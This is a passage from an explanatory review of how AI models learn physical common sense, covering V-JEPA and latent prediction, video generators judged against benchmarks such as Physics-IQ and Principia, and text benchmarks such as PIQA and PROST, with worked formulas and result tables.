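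Asking the World also overtakes GPT-5.5 on CLEVRER's predictive questions, so not all simulation methods share PhysMind's weakness there. Liquids, cloth, ropes and soft balls are harder. On ContPhy, a benchmark that covers all four, the system scored 70.6 percent, compared with 42.5 for Gemini alone and 67.0 for GPT-5.5, which again saw eight frames. It led GPT-5.5 by 11 points on prediction but trailed it by 6 on counterfactuals, the reverse of PhysMind's pattern. One possible reason is that a simulation fitted to a liquid's behaviour in one setting may be inaccurate in another.

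The researchers also filmed 60 real scenes. Asking the World scored 85 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 35 percent on questions about what would have happened on a billiards table if one of the balls had not been there. On questions about what toy cars would do next, they scored 60 and 50 percent. Each type of scene had only 20 questions, so the toy car scores differ by just two answers.

In other work, a model writes the simulation itself. *VisPhyWorld* (2026) tests whether a model shown two frames of a video can write a program that recreates the scene and continues the motion. Researchers can then read the program to see what physical assumptions it contains. A simulation's output can be hard for a language model to use. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) starts from the finding that language models reason better about events, such as collisions, than about long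 lists of positions, and uses learned code to turn the positions into events.

### When to simulate

A machine also has to decide when to simulate. In *Integrating Simulation and Chain-of-thought Reasoning in Multimodal-Language Models For Physical Reasoning*, Wang, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) compared simulation with step-by-step reasoning in words, on questions about bouncing balls and an hourglass filled with liquid. Their simulator was a model that generated video from an opening frame. With Gemini 3 Pro, simulation did 10 points better on counterfactual questions about the liquid. Reasoning in words did up to 27 points better on questions about the balls' properties.

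The researchers then trained a small network to choose between the two methods from the question and the first frame. For each training question, they tried both methods five times and calculated

y = (success rate of simulation) / (success rate of simulation + success rate of reasoning)

If simulation succeeds in four of five attempts and reasoning in two of five, y is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.67. The network learns to estimate y for new questions and chooses simulation if its estimate is above 0.53. The threshold is slightly over one half because simulation uses more resources, so if both methods succeed three times, the network chooses reasoning.

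With Gemini 3 Pro, the network sent 48 percent of counterfactual questions to the simulator but only 28 percent of questions about properties, although it was never given the question types. The combined system scored higher on average than either method alone. When a general vision-language model made the choice instead, it gave simulation a probability near zero for most questions.

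## Learning physics by predicting the hidden parts of videos

Interaction networks receive the position and mass of every object, and PLATO receives an outline of each one. Some researchers think a network can learn how objects behave from video alone, without this information or a built-in concept of an object.

### A network that judged block towers

Lerer, Gross and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Physical Intuition of Block Towers by Example*, tested an early version of this idea at Facebook. They used a game engine to build 180,000 random stacks of two to four cubes and record what happened to each. Their network, PhysNet, took only a still picture of a tower as input and predicted whether the tower would fall and where each block would be up to four seconds later.

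PhysNet was right about 89.1 percent of new simulated towers, better than the best of ten human participants. On 493 stacks of real wooden cubes, it scored 66.7 percent, about the same as people. Earlier training on ordinary photographs seemed to help with the real cubes. A similar network scored 69 percent on them with that training and 59 percent without it, though its score on simulated towers was the same either way.

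After training only on towers of two and three blocks, PhysNet made correct predictions for 77.3 percent of simulated four-block towers, compared with 84.7 percent when its training included them, so it had not simply memorised its examples. Covering parts of a picture with a grey patch showed that the prediction depended mainly on unstable joints and on blocks that held the tower up.

Lerer and colleagues accepted that such networks need many thousands of examples and do badly on scenes far from their training. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) points out that PhysNet needed 100,000 to 200,000 scenes to learn a single judgement about a narrow range of towers. Battaglia and colleagues' simulation model could also answer questions about heavy blocks and bumped tables. Training PhysNet also required the right answer for every tower, which is easy to get from a game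 engine but not from ordinary video.

### LeCun's case against predicting pixels

A network can learn from ordinary video without labels if the training program hides part of each clip and uses the hidden part as the answer. The most obvious method, having the network fill in the missing pixels, works badly when several outcomes are possible. When PhysNet could not predict exactly where a block would land, it showed the block as a faint blur over a wide area.

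Suppose a pixel will be white (1) if a cup falls to the left and black (0) if it falls to the right, and both are equally likely. If the error is the squared difference, a prediction of 1 or 0 has an average error of 0.5, while a prediction of 0.5 has an error of 0.25. The network therefore learns to predict grey, which matches neither outcome.

Yann LeCun, then in charge of AI research at Meta, argued that most of this effort is also wasted, because much of the detail in a video is unpredictable and irrelevant. In an example from Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, a driver needs to anticipate what nearby cars will do but not the position of each leaf on the trees.

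The number of pixels makes the problem worse. Suppose leaves cover 50,000 pixels of a frame, a ball covers 50, and the error on each pixel is at most 1. Predicting the ball in completely the wrong place makes about 100 pixels wrong, so it adds at most about 100 to the total error. Reducing the error on each leaf pixel by 0.002 would lower the total by the same amount. Training can therefore reward a slightly better picture of the leaves as much as knowing where the ball goes.

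After OpenAI presented its video generator Sora as a step towards simulating the world, LeCun called modelling the world by generating pixels "wasteful and doomed to failure", according to The Decoder's *Meta's chief AI researcher says OpenAI's "world simulator" Sora is a dead end*. The argument about leaves gives more reason to think this approach is wasteful than to think it will fail, since a large enough network might learn about both the leaves and the ball.

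### How latent prediction works

LeCun's alternative, which he proposed in 2022, is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It uses latent prediction, which means that the network predicts its own abstract encoding of the hidden video instead of the pixels. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) introduced V-JEPA, a family of video models trained only in this way. One training step works as follows:

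1. The program takes a clip of 16 frames, about three seconds long, and cuts it into 1,568 patches. Each patch is 16 pixels wide, 16 pixels high and two frames long.
2. It hides large blocks of patches, in the same place throughout the clip, so that the network can't copy the answer from a neighbouring frame.
3. An encoder turns each visible patch into a list of numbers, taking the other visible patches into account.
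4. A second network, the target encoder, does the same for the complete clip.
5. A predictor receives the encodings of the visible patches and the positions of the hidden ones. It predicts what the target encoder produced for the hidden patches.
6. The program adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the error.
7. It moves the target encoder slightly towards the encoder.

If pᵢ is the predicted encoding of hidden patch i, tᵢ is the target, and there are M hidden patches, the error (or loss) is

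L = (1/M) Σᵢ |pᵢ − tᵢ|

where |pᵢ − tᵢ| means the sum of the differences between the two lists, ignoring their signs. If the target is (0.2, −0.5, 1.0) and the prediction is (0.1, −0.1, 0.8), the patch contributes 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.7. Real encodings are much longer.

The last step updates each weight (adjustable number) in the target encoder by the rule

new target weight = α × old target weight + (1 − α) × encoder weight

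Garrido and colleagues start training with α at 0.998. At that value, if a weight is 0.5 in the target encoder and 0.6 in the encoder, the new target weight is 0.5002.

The target encoder changes slowly to prevent collapse, in which both encoders produce the same list of numbers for every video. The predictor would then always be right, but the network would have learned nothing. The program therefore never adjusts the target encoder directly to make prediction easier. This works in practice, although the encoders can still partly collapse if the adjustments become too small near the end of training.

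The encoder can also reduce the error by leaving out whatever the predictor can't predict, such as the fluttering of leaves. LeCun wanted this behaviour, but predictable things are not always important. A blank wall is easy to predict, while it may be very hard to predict whether a wobbling cup will fall.

Predicting pixels may still be a good way to train the encoder that produces the prediction targets, even if pixels are a poor final target. In *Rethinking JEPA*, Li, Huang and colleagues at Apple (2026) trained an encoder by predicting pixels, then froze it and trained a second network to predict its encodings. Their method achieved state-of-the-art results on video benchmarks.

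### Surprise at impossible videos

Garrido and colleagues used the error in V-JEPA's predicted encodings as a measure of its surprise. They had not trained it on the test videos or to spot impossible events. It picked out the impossible video in 98 percent of pairs on IntPhys, 66 percent on GRASP, which is also computer-generated, and 62 percent on InfLevel, which uses films of real objects. The IntPhys result is now in doubt, because *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* reports that the best models, including V-JEPA 2, score only about 71 percent on a version of IntPhys rebuilt to remove a shortcut in the rendering.

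VideoMAEv2, a network that predicts pixels, did little better than untrained networks, as did two vision-language models of the time, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These comparisons are not quite like for like, because VideoMAEv2 had different training data and the vision-language models had to identify the impossible video. Gemini failed to choose in 10 to 15 percent of cases, which counted as errors. The researchers did not conclude that such models can't learn intuitive physics. For each model and property, they reported the best score across different numbers of opening frames.

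A smaller version of V-JEPA did much better on some properties than on others:

| Benchmark | Property | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Object permanence | 85.7 | 51.4 |
| IntPhys | Continuity | 86.3 | 51.2 |
| IntPhys | Constant shape | 83.7 | 51.7 |
| GRASP | Support | 98.1 | 58.4 |
| GRASP | Gravity | 74.9 | 55.3 |
| GRASP | Object permanence | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| GRASP | Continuity | 65.0 | 55.0 |
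| GRASP | Inertia | 62.0 | 54.3 |
| InfLevel | Object permanence | 72.1 | 52.5 |

*Percentage of pairs in which the impossible video caused more surprise, averaged over five trained and 20 untrained networks, from Garrido and colleagues. The table lists only properties with a statistically significant gain.*

V-JEPA showed no significant gain on collisions, solidity or constant colour in GRASP, or on gravity and solidity in InfLevel. The InfLevel failures may reflect limited memory more than a poor grasp of physics. Each of those tests begins with a separate clip that shows, for example, whether a cup has a bottom, and without it nobody could tell which of the later videos is impossible. But V-JEPA can process only three or four seconds of video at a time.

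Memory doesn't explain the result on collisions. The researchers suggest that V-JEPA sees too few frames per second to follow a collision, or that objects seldom interact in its training videos. They also consider that a learner may have to handle objects to understand how they affect one another.

### How much video it takes

Garrido and colleagues then varied the training to find out what the IntPhys result depended on. A network with only 115 million parameters still scored over 85 percent. Another, trained on 128 hours of instructional videos, scored above 70 percent on every property. The researchers kept the total amount of training fixed at the equivalent of 30 years of video, so this network went through the 128 hours about 2,000 times. Its scores therefore don't show that a single pass would be enough.

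The kind of video mattered more than the amount. Models learned the most physics from instructional videos, such as cooking lessons. They learned almost none from short clips of people doing things like throwing or uncovering an object, though that collection was also much smaller. What was hidden mattered less. Hiding patches at random lowered scores by about 5 points on IntPhys and about 20 on ordinary video classification. Also hiding the end of each clip, which is closer to predicting the future, lowered the IntPhys score slightly.

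The researchers concluded that a system can acquire an understanding of intuitive physics through "a general learning principle", without hardwired core knowledge. Micha Heilbron, a cognitive scientist at the University of Amsterdam, found it compelling that this kind of physics can be learned without innate assumptions, according to Quanta Magazine's *How One AI Model Creates a Physical Intuition of Its Environment*. The claim concerns machines, and infants could still be born with concepts that a machine can learn. V-JEPA also has a little built-in knowledge, since it receives the position of every patch in space and time.

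### Larger models and finer detail

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) kept the method but increased the training set from 2 million to 22 million videos and images, the model from 300 million to over a billion parameters, and the clips from 16 to 64 frames. Together with longer training and higher-resolution video, these changes raised average accuracy on six recognition tasks by 4 points, to 88.2 percent. Those tasks involve naming objects and actions, so they don't show whether the model got better at intuitive physics.

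The first V-JEPA made predictions from video alone. For V-JEPA 2, the researchers froze the trained encoder and added a second predictor, which uses a robot arm's movement to help predict the encoding of the next frame. They trained this predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video. The main model's memory still covered only a few seconds.

V-JEPA 2's encodings also contained little information about exactly what was where in a scene. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) traced this to the loss, which measured error only on the hidden patches, so the encoder could use a visible patch's numbers to store information about the whole scene instead of that patch. Applying a weighted version of the loss to visible patches too raised the score for outlining objects from 22.2 to 33.8, but lowered accuracy at recognising actions from 72.8 to 62.5 percent. Also applying the loss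 at several layers of the encoder brought action recognition back to 72.1 percent and raised the outlining score to 38.6. More precise positions ought to help with collisions, where the first V-JEPA showed no significant gain.

### Uncertainty, sound and longer predictions

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, told Quanta Magazine that V-JEPA lacked "a proper encoding of uncertainty". V-JEPA makes a single prediction for each hidden patch. It can ignore details such as leaves, but if a cup might fall either way, its one prediction has to cover both outcomes, much like a pixel predictor that outputs grey. *VJEPA* (2026) describes a separate, similarly named model, variational JEPA, that predicts a probability distribution over future encodings instead.

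In November 2026, Meta researchers introduced JEP-AV, which adds sound, in *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*. A single encoder processes video and raw audio on a shared timeline. The model learns to predict the hidden parts of each, and half-second chunks of one from the other. It predicts how closely an encoding matches each of a set of learned reference encodings, called prototypes, rather than predicting the numbers in the encoding directly. With half-second chunks, using prototypes improved the encodings, while direct prediction made them worse.

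In one test, a model must choose which of two options matches a sound or a silent video. With computer-generated clips, the larger JEP-AV was right 84 percent of the time when the options differed in timing, but only 46 percent of the time, no better than guessing, when they differed in an object's material. People scored about 95 percent on timing and 97 percent on material.

Garrido and colleagues suggested that understanding interactions between objects might require a hierarchical JEPA. In October 2026, LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, released one, mainly for planning, described in *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026). It has up to four levels, each of which predicts in its own encoding. Each higher level takes its input from the level below and predicts in steps twice as long, so one step at the fourth level covers eight at the first. To prevent collapse, the loss includes a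 penalty that keeps the encodings spread out, instead of relying on a slowly changing target encoder.

The higher levels have to predict further ahead, so they should drop details that change too quickly to predict. To check this, the researchers used probes, small networks trained to recover a particular fact from the encodings. In a simulated maze, the position of a four-legged robot was easy to recover at every level, but the pose of its legs became harder to recover at higher levels. In another simulation, the higher levels lost track of a distracting object that sometimes jumped to a random place.

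The higher levels discarded much less detail when the task was to push or pick up a block, because the fastest and slowest parts of those scenes change at more similar rates. H-JEPA therefore seems to filter out detail according to how quickly it changes. This helps in a maze, where the robot's legs move much faster than its position changes, but helps less when a gripper and the block it pushes move together.

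## Video generators as simulators of the physical world

A video generator produces video from a text prompt, an image or a few opening frames. It has to produce every visual detail, including each leaf on a tree, which V-JEPA can leave out of its predictions. Supporters of this approach think that training a model to generate video teaches it physics, because it can hardly continue a video of a falling cup convincingly without learning something about how cups fall.

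OpenAI made the best-known case for treating video generators as physical simulators in February 2024, when it presented Sora. In *Video generation models as world simulators*, it called scaling up such models "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". It cited behaviour that nobody had programmed, such as objects often still being there after a passer-by had walked in front of them, and a man leaving a bite mark in a burger. OpenAI also admitted that Sora got many basic interactions wrong, such as glass breaking.

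In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) from Google DeepMind gave the generator Veo 3 a picture and an instruction for each of dozens of tasks it had not been specifically trained to do, such as outlining objects or moving a marker through a maze. Veo 3 solved 78 percent of small mazes when given ten attempts at each, compared with 14 percent for its predecessor. This is good evidence that generators learn more than how things look, though a maze tests planning more than physics.

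In October 2026 Google DeepMind announced Genie 4, which generates a scene in real time while the user changes it. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) lists "advanced physics" among the model's features. Google says the model can simulate collisions and aerodynamics and keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3 (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*). Google also calls the model early and experimental, and says longer sessions can still produce visual inconsistencies. Demonstrations show that a generator can simulate a collision correctly, but they don't measure how often it does.

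### How a diffusion model makes video

Most current generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. In training, the program takes a real video and mixes random noise into every value in it:

noisy value = √(1 − β) × original value + √β × noise

Here β, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of noise. If β is 0.36, the original value is 0.5 and the noise is 1, the noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1. The network receives the noisy video, usually with a text description, and estimates the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between this estimate and the added noise. To make a new video, the program starts with pure noise and removes some of the estimated noise at each of many steps until the picture is clear. Different starting noise gives different videos, so the same prompt can produce a cup that falls left or one that falls right, rather than a grey average of the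 two.

A learned simulator computes a ball's next position from its current one, whereas a typical video diffusion model removes noise from all the frames together. Any physics the diffusion model has must come from what it has learned about which videos look real.

### Inside and outside the training range

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly which videos a commercial generator was trained on, so it is hard to tell whether a correct video reflects a general rule or a similar clip in the training data. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, avoided this problem by training their own diffusion models on simple simulated videos. In these videos, balls rolled at a constant speed, collided or followed the curved path of a thrown object, and the models had to continue each video from its opening frames.

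When the sizes and speeds were within the training range, the errors were small, and they shrank with more data and larger models. Outside that range, the errors were roughly ten times as large, and neither more data nor a larger model helped.

The mistakes suggested that the models were copying the nearest training example. One model was trained only on videos of fast balls and mirror images of those videos. When continuing a video of a slow ball moving to the right, it sometimes sped the ball up and sometimes sent it back to the left. Another model, trained on red balls and blue squares, turned a blue ball into a blue square. Tests that set one feature against another in this way showed that the models matched colour first, then size, then speed, and shape last, which is a poor order for predicting motion because colour has no effect on how a ball rolls.

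The models did better with new combinations of familiar objects. When the researchers raised the number of scene templates in training from 6 to 60, the share of videos that people judged abnormal fell from 67 to 10 percent. Most everyday scenes are new combinations of familiar things, so this result is more encouraging for large generators than the failures with unfamiliar speeds. But the models were small and the videos very plain, so the experiments can't show the limits of a generator trained on millions of real clips.

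### Physics-IQ

In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues tested the large generators themselves by filming real experiments and asking the models to continue the recordings. Their benchmark, Physics-IQ, has 66 scenarios covering solid objects, fluids, light, heat and magnetism. Many are deliberately unusual, so a model can't rely on a common pattern. In one, a rubber duck stands in the middle of a row of dominoes and stops the chain reaction.

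The researchers filmed each of the 66 scenarios twice with three cameras, producing 396 eight-second videos. A model receives a description and either the first three seconds of a video or only the last frame of that opening, and has to generate the remaining five seconds. In the domino scene, that frame shows the first domino tipping but not yet touching the second.

The program finds motion by checking which pixels change from one frame to the next. It then compares the generated video with the recording in four ways:

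1. Where does anything move? The score is the area in which both videos show motion, divided by the area in which at least one does.
2. Where and when does it move? The program makes the same comparison frame by frame.
3. Where and how much does it move? A pendulum crosses the same spot repeatedly, while a rolling ball crosses it once.
4. How different are the pixels? This is the average squared difference between the two videos.

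Suppose a real ball's path covers 100 squares of the picture and the generated path covers 80, with 60 in common. Together the two paths cover 120 squares, so the first score is 60/120 = 0.5. Two real recordings of the same experiment average only 0.678 on this measure, so the generated video gets 0.5/0.678, or 74 percent of what is realistically possible. The overall score averages the first three percentages and subtracts a penalty for any pixel error beyond that between two real recordings.

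None of the first eight systems came close to a score of 100. To measure realism separately, the researchers showed Gemini 1.5 Pro a real and a generated video of each scene and asked it which was generated. Accuracy near 50 percent means Gemini could hardly tell them apart.

| Generator | Input | Physics-IQ score | Generated video identified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoPoet | Several frames | 29.5 | 77.3 |
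| Lumiere | Several frames | 23.0 | 86.9 |
| Runway Gen 3 | One frame | 22.8 | 74.8 |
| VideoPoet | One frame | 20.3 | 85.4 |
| Lumiere | One frame | 19.0 | 79.8 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | One frame | 14.8 | 81.3 |
| Pika 1.0 | One frame | 13.0 | 80.5 |
| Sora | One frame | 10.0 | 55.6 |

*Results from Motamed and colleagues.*

Sora's videos were the most realistic but had the lowest physics score. Across the eight systems, the correlation between realism and physical accuracy was −0.46, which is not statistically significant. Without Sora, the figures in the table give a weak positive correlation of about 0.2. Eight systems are too few to rule out a moderate link in either direction.

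Some of Sora's low score has little to do with physics. Sora often cut to another camera angle despite instructions to keep the camera still, and the scoring program counts a change of view as motion all over the picture. But the generators also made plain physical mistakes. When a burning match went into water, Runway Gen 3 produced a photorealistic video in which a candle appeared from nowhere and lit up.

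People mostly agreed with the scores. In a comparison of 25 scenes for each system, they almost never found the generated video more plausible than the real one. They also preferred the higher-scoring system in three of four pairings between systems.

### The audit of Physics-IQ

Developers soon began to report Physics-IQ scores for new models and to use the benchmark to improve them, so errors in the benchmark started to matter. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) checked the 198 test videos and made corrections to 57.6 percent of them. Two of the benchmark's original researchers advised on the audit.

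In 69 cases the text prompt was wrong or unclear. One described a tennis ball rolling out of a pipe towards a rubber duck but did not indicate its speed, and a generator produced a video in which the ball stopped before reaching the duck. The new prompt states that the ball hits the duck, so the model only has to predict what happens next. The researchers also rewrote all the prompts in the style that each developer recommends, with firmer instructions to keep the camera still and add nothing to the scene. In one test the duck sits on a table, and under the old prompt the generator Wan 2.2 had added a hand that interacted with it.

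Another 59 videos, some of which also had unclear prompts, contained motion unrelated to the experiment, such as the apparatus turning. The audit removed this motion from the comparison. It also changed the formula so that each video counts equally and pixel error makes up a quarter of the score. In the original formula, pixel error hardly mattered. Sora's pixel error was 15 times the error between two real takes, but this lowered Sora's score by only about 3 points.

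| Generator | Original test | Verified test |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |

*Average of four runs, out of 100, from Rädsch and colleagues.*

Of the 15 possible pairs among the six generators, the audit left 11 in the same order and reversed four. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, is therefore (11 − 4)/15, or about 0.47. Identical rankings would give 1 and unrelated ones about 0. The original benchmark was thus a rough guide to which generator was better, though the audit supports its main finding that all six fall far short of real footage.

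Sora 2's results show how a single score can mislead. With the original prompts and formula, it scored 42.8 in October 2025, 13.5 in December and 12.7 in April 2026. The October figure comes from one run, but the four April runs varied by less than a point on average, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Pixel error rose more than eightfold over the same period, which a moving camera would cause. The new prompts reduced unwanted camera movement and, with nothing else changed, doubled the April score to 25.3.

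### Testing a generator without generating anything

Comparison with a recording also penalises videos that show a different but equally possible outcome, so some benchmarks use human judges instead. In *VideoPhy-2* (2025), people rated generated videos of about 200 kinds of action, such as playing sports and using tools. On the harder prompts, only 22 percent of even the best generator's videos both matched the prompt and were consistent with everyday physics. But human ratings are expensive, and a video's appearance can sway them.

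*LikePhys* (Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues, 2025) tests video diffusion models without judging the videos they generate. It adapts the violation-of-expectation method, using matched pairs of computer-made videos, one physically possible and one impossible. In the impossible video, a ball might bounce higher than its starting point, or a shadow might point the wrong way. The test adds the same noise to both videos and measures how accurately the model estimates that noise. A smaller error roughly means that the model assigns the video a higher likelihood. The model gets the pair wrong if its error on the possible video is equal to or larger than its error on the impossible one.

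The 12 models' average error rates ranged from 43.6 percent for Hunyuan T2V to 60.8 percent for AnimateDiff, one of the oldest, and five models did worse than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Error rates also varied widely by scenario. The larger version of Wan 2.1 was wrong on only 13 percent of pairs with pendulums and 15 percent with falling droplets, but on 64 percent with rivers and 63 percent with draped cloth.

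Six models denoised the impossible video of waving cloth better than the possible one more than 80 percent of the time. Chance would give about 50 percent, so something other than physics must have made the impossible videos easier to denoise. The same influence could raise a model's score on other scenes. Yuan and colleagues nevertheless found that their measure agreed well with people's judgements of the videos that the models generate.

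The reported error rates also clearly tend to fall as models grow. The larger Wan 2.1 model had an error rate of 43.8 percent, compared with 48.0 percent for the smaller one, which has about a tenth as many parameters. One exception is CogVideoX, whose 5-billion-parameter version did slightly worse than its 2-billion-parameter version.

### Two objects in one scene

*WorldBench*, from January 2026, tests physical concepts separately, from broad ideas such as object permanence to specific properties such as friction and viscosity. None of the models it tested was consistent enough for reliable simulation. Properties like friction are hard to measure in generated videos because nobody knows the true size of the objects or how much time passes between frames, so a ball that seems to fall too slowly might be large and far away.

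*Principia* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by comparing two objects in the same scene. Two blocks of the same material but different mass should take the same time to slide down identical ramps, whatever the scale or frame rate. If two balls fall from different heights, the ratio of the heights should equal the square of the ratio of the times, so a ball dropped from four times as high should take twice as long. The benchmark has 529 scenes covering eight such relations. Each generator receives a text prompt and the first frame, based on a real recording.

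For most of the relations, the program calculates two quantities, a and b, that should be equal, and the score is

S = 1 − |a − b| / (|a| + |b|)

If one block takes 1 second and the other takes 1.5, the score is 1 − 0.5/2.5 = 0.8. For collisions and launched balls, the program only checks which object went further. Real footage scores between 0.88 and 1 on every relation.

| Generator | Friction | Rolling | Gravity | Pendulum | Momentum | All eight |
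|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 (14 billion parameters) | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Gemini Omni | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Wan 2.2 (5 billion) | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Cosmos 2.5 (14 billion) | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Cosmos 2.5 (2 billion) | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

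*Selected scores from Thozhiyoor and colleagues.*

All six score about 0.8 on VBench, a standard test of visual quality. Gemini Omni is the most relevant to the newest claims, because Google says the model anchors Genie 4's simulations in real-world appearance and behaviour. Genie 4 came out a month after Principia.

The low totals combine two kinds of failure. Some videos get the timing wrong, and others lack the basic expected motion and score zero. In some videos by the smaller Cosmos model, for example, balls hovered in the air and blocks stayed where they were on the ramp. A pair of times would have to differ by a factor of almost four to score 0.42, but few of the timing errors need be that large, because the zeros lower the total. A score of 0.42 therefore doesn't mean that a typical video gets the relation 42 percent right.

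The pattern of scores also suggests that the generators may simply be moving both objects in the same way. Doing so would earn full marks on friction, where the blocks should arrive together, and nearly full marks on rolling, where a solid cylinder should take only about 13 percent less time than a thin hollow one. It would fail on momentum, where one block should go further than the other. Gemini Omni and the larger Wan model do best on friction and rolling and very badly on momentum. Veo 3.1 gave two pendulums of different lengths similar swings, and moved two blocks the same distance after unequal collisions. The good friction scores are therefore weak evidence that these generators represent the effect of mass.

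### Whether the errors are shrinking

Supporters of video generators can reply that these are early models and that the errors are shrinking as models grow. Scores on the Physics-IQ benchmark give this some support. In the first results, the best score from a single frame was 22.8. With the original prompts and formula, Wan 2.2 later reached 35.4, and Sora 2 reached 42.8 in its October run, compared with 10.0 for the first Sora. Steadier cameras and developers tuning their models to the benchmark may explain part of the gain, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

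In Principia, Thozhiyoor and colleagues conclude that a larger network does not improve physical consistency, but in their results the larger version of each model has the higher total score. The smaller version of Wan 2.2 scored 0.21 and the larger 0.42. They are right that some abilities get worse with size. On bouncing balls, the smaller Cosmos model scored 0.27 and the larger 0.18. Neither comparison isolates the effect of size. The larger Wan model, for instance, also took 66 minutes to make a video, while the smaller one took seven.

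Kang and colleagues' results suggest that a model that copies its nearest training examples would also score better on familiar scenes as its training set grows, because a larger set contains closer examples. To show that scale teaches general rules, researchers would need to find that errors shrink on motion well outside the training data, but they can't check what commercial generators were trained on. For some uses, it may not matter much whether a model has learned general rules or copies examples. A generator trained on enough videos of falling cups could predict the next fall well without any general rule, but a robot relying on it would struggle with an object unlike any in those videos.

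## Physical common sense from text

Language models can learn from text that dropped cups break, because recipes, repair manuals, accident reports and novels describe what people did to objects and what happened next. Video generators have to learn such facts from footage.

A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text. Suppose its training stories contain many dropped cups, half of which land on tiles and half on carpet. The cups break nine times out of ten on tiles and one time in ten on carpet. The error for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the outcome in the story. A model that ignores the floor does best by giving breaking a probability of 0.5, for an average error of 0.69. A model that takes the floor into account can give breaking a probability of 0.9 on tiles and 0.1 on carpet, for an average error of 0.33. Because training reduces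 this error, it favors learning how the floor affects whether a cup breaks.

That example needs only an association between "tiles" and "smashed", but longer passages can demand more. If someone swapped the cup for a plastic one two pages earlier, a model has to keep track of the swap to predict the ending well. Text also conveys physical facts without stating them. "She walked into the house" implies that the house is bigger than she is, and *PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier work that recovered the relative sizes of objects from text alone.

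### What writers leave out

The main objection to learning physical common sense from text is reporting bias, the tendency of writers to leave out what everyone knows. In an example from Bisk and colleagues, people rarely write that it is a bad idea to apply eyeshadow with a toothpick. People also rarely write that a cup stayed where they put it. Cups probably break more often in stories than in real kitchens, so a model that learned only how often things happen in text would predict too many accidents.

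A model can know something that its training text never states. It could work out the problem with the toothpick, for example, from facts that people do write down, such as that toothpicks are pointed and eyes are easy to injure. Reporting bias is therefore a reason to test whether models can combine what they have read, and researchers have built several such tests.

### PIQA

Each item in Bisk and colleagues' benchmark, PIQA (Physical Interaction: Question Answering), gives a household goal and two ways to reach it, only one of which is sensible. In one item, the goal is to find something small lost on a carpet, and the choice is between covering the end of a vacuum cleaner with a hair net or with a solid seal before switching it on. Even someone who has never seen this trick can tell that the net will let air through and catch the object, while the seal will block the suction.

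Reporting bias affected the people who wrote the questions too. When the researchers asked them to think of tasks and tools freely, the writers kept choosing kitchen and garage tools such as forks and hammers. The researchers then showed them projects from Instructables, a website of do-it-yourself instructions, for inspiration. For each item, the writer supplied a goal, a solution that works and a similar one that doesn't. In about 60 percent of the items, the two solutions differ by only one or two words.

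Writers can give away the answer through their style, so the researchers filtered the items with an algorithm called AFLite:

1. They trained BERT, a language model from Google, on 5,000 of the items.
2. BERT turned each remaining item into a list of numbers.
3. Many simple classifiers, each trained on a random part of the data, tried to pick the right answer from those numbers.
4. The program discarded items that the classifiers found too easy.

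After filtering, PIQA had more than 16,000 items for training and about 5,000 more for development and testing. People got 94.9 percent right by majority vote. The best model, RoBERTa, scored 77.1 percent after training on PIQA, while guessing would score 50 percent. BERT scored 66.8 percent, the lowest of the three models, but the filter had removed items that BERT's encodings made easy, so these first results exaggerate how far it was behind the others.

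RoBERTa's mistakes suggest that it had learned more about objects than about relations. It got 90 percent of items right when the solutions differed by the word "spoon", but did little better than chance when they differed by "before", "after", "top" or "bottom". For instance, it failed to identify that the way to remove a strawberry's stem with a straw is to push the straw up from the bottom, not down from the top.

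Bisk and colleagues expected that a model might eventually match people by training heavily on similar material. They thought this would not achieve their goal, which was for models to learn about the world by interacting with it.

### Simple concepts and their use

PIQA's items cover so many objects and techniques that a wrong answer doesn't reveal which concept a model lacks. *PROST* (Aroca-Ouellette, Paik and colleagues, 2021) tests ten simple concepts separately, such as mass, height and whether something can break, roll or stack. Its 18,736 questions come from 14 templates filled with common objects. A typical one describes someone dropping a glass, a pillow, a coin and a pen from a balcony, and the model has to choose which is most likely to break. There are no training questions from which a model could learn the style of the test.

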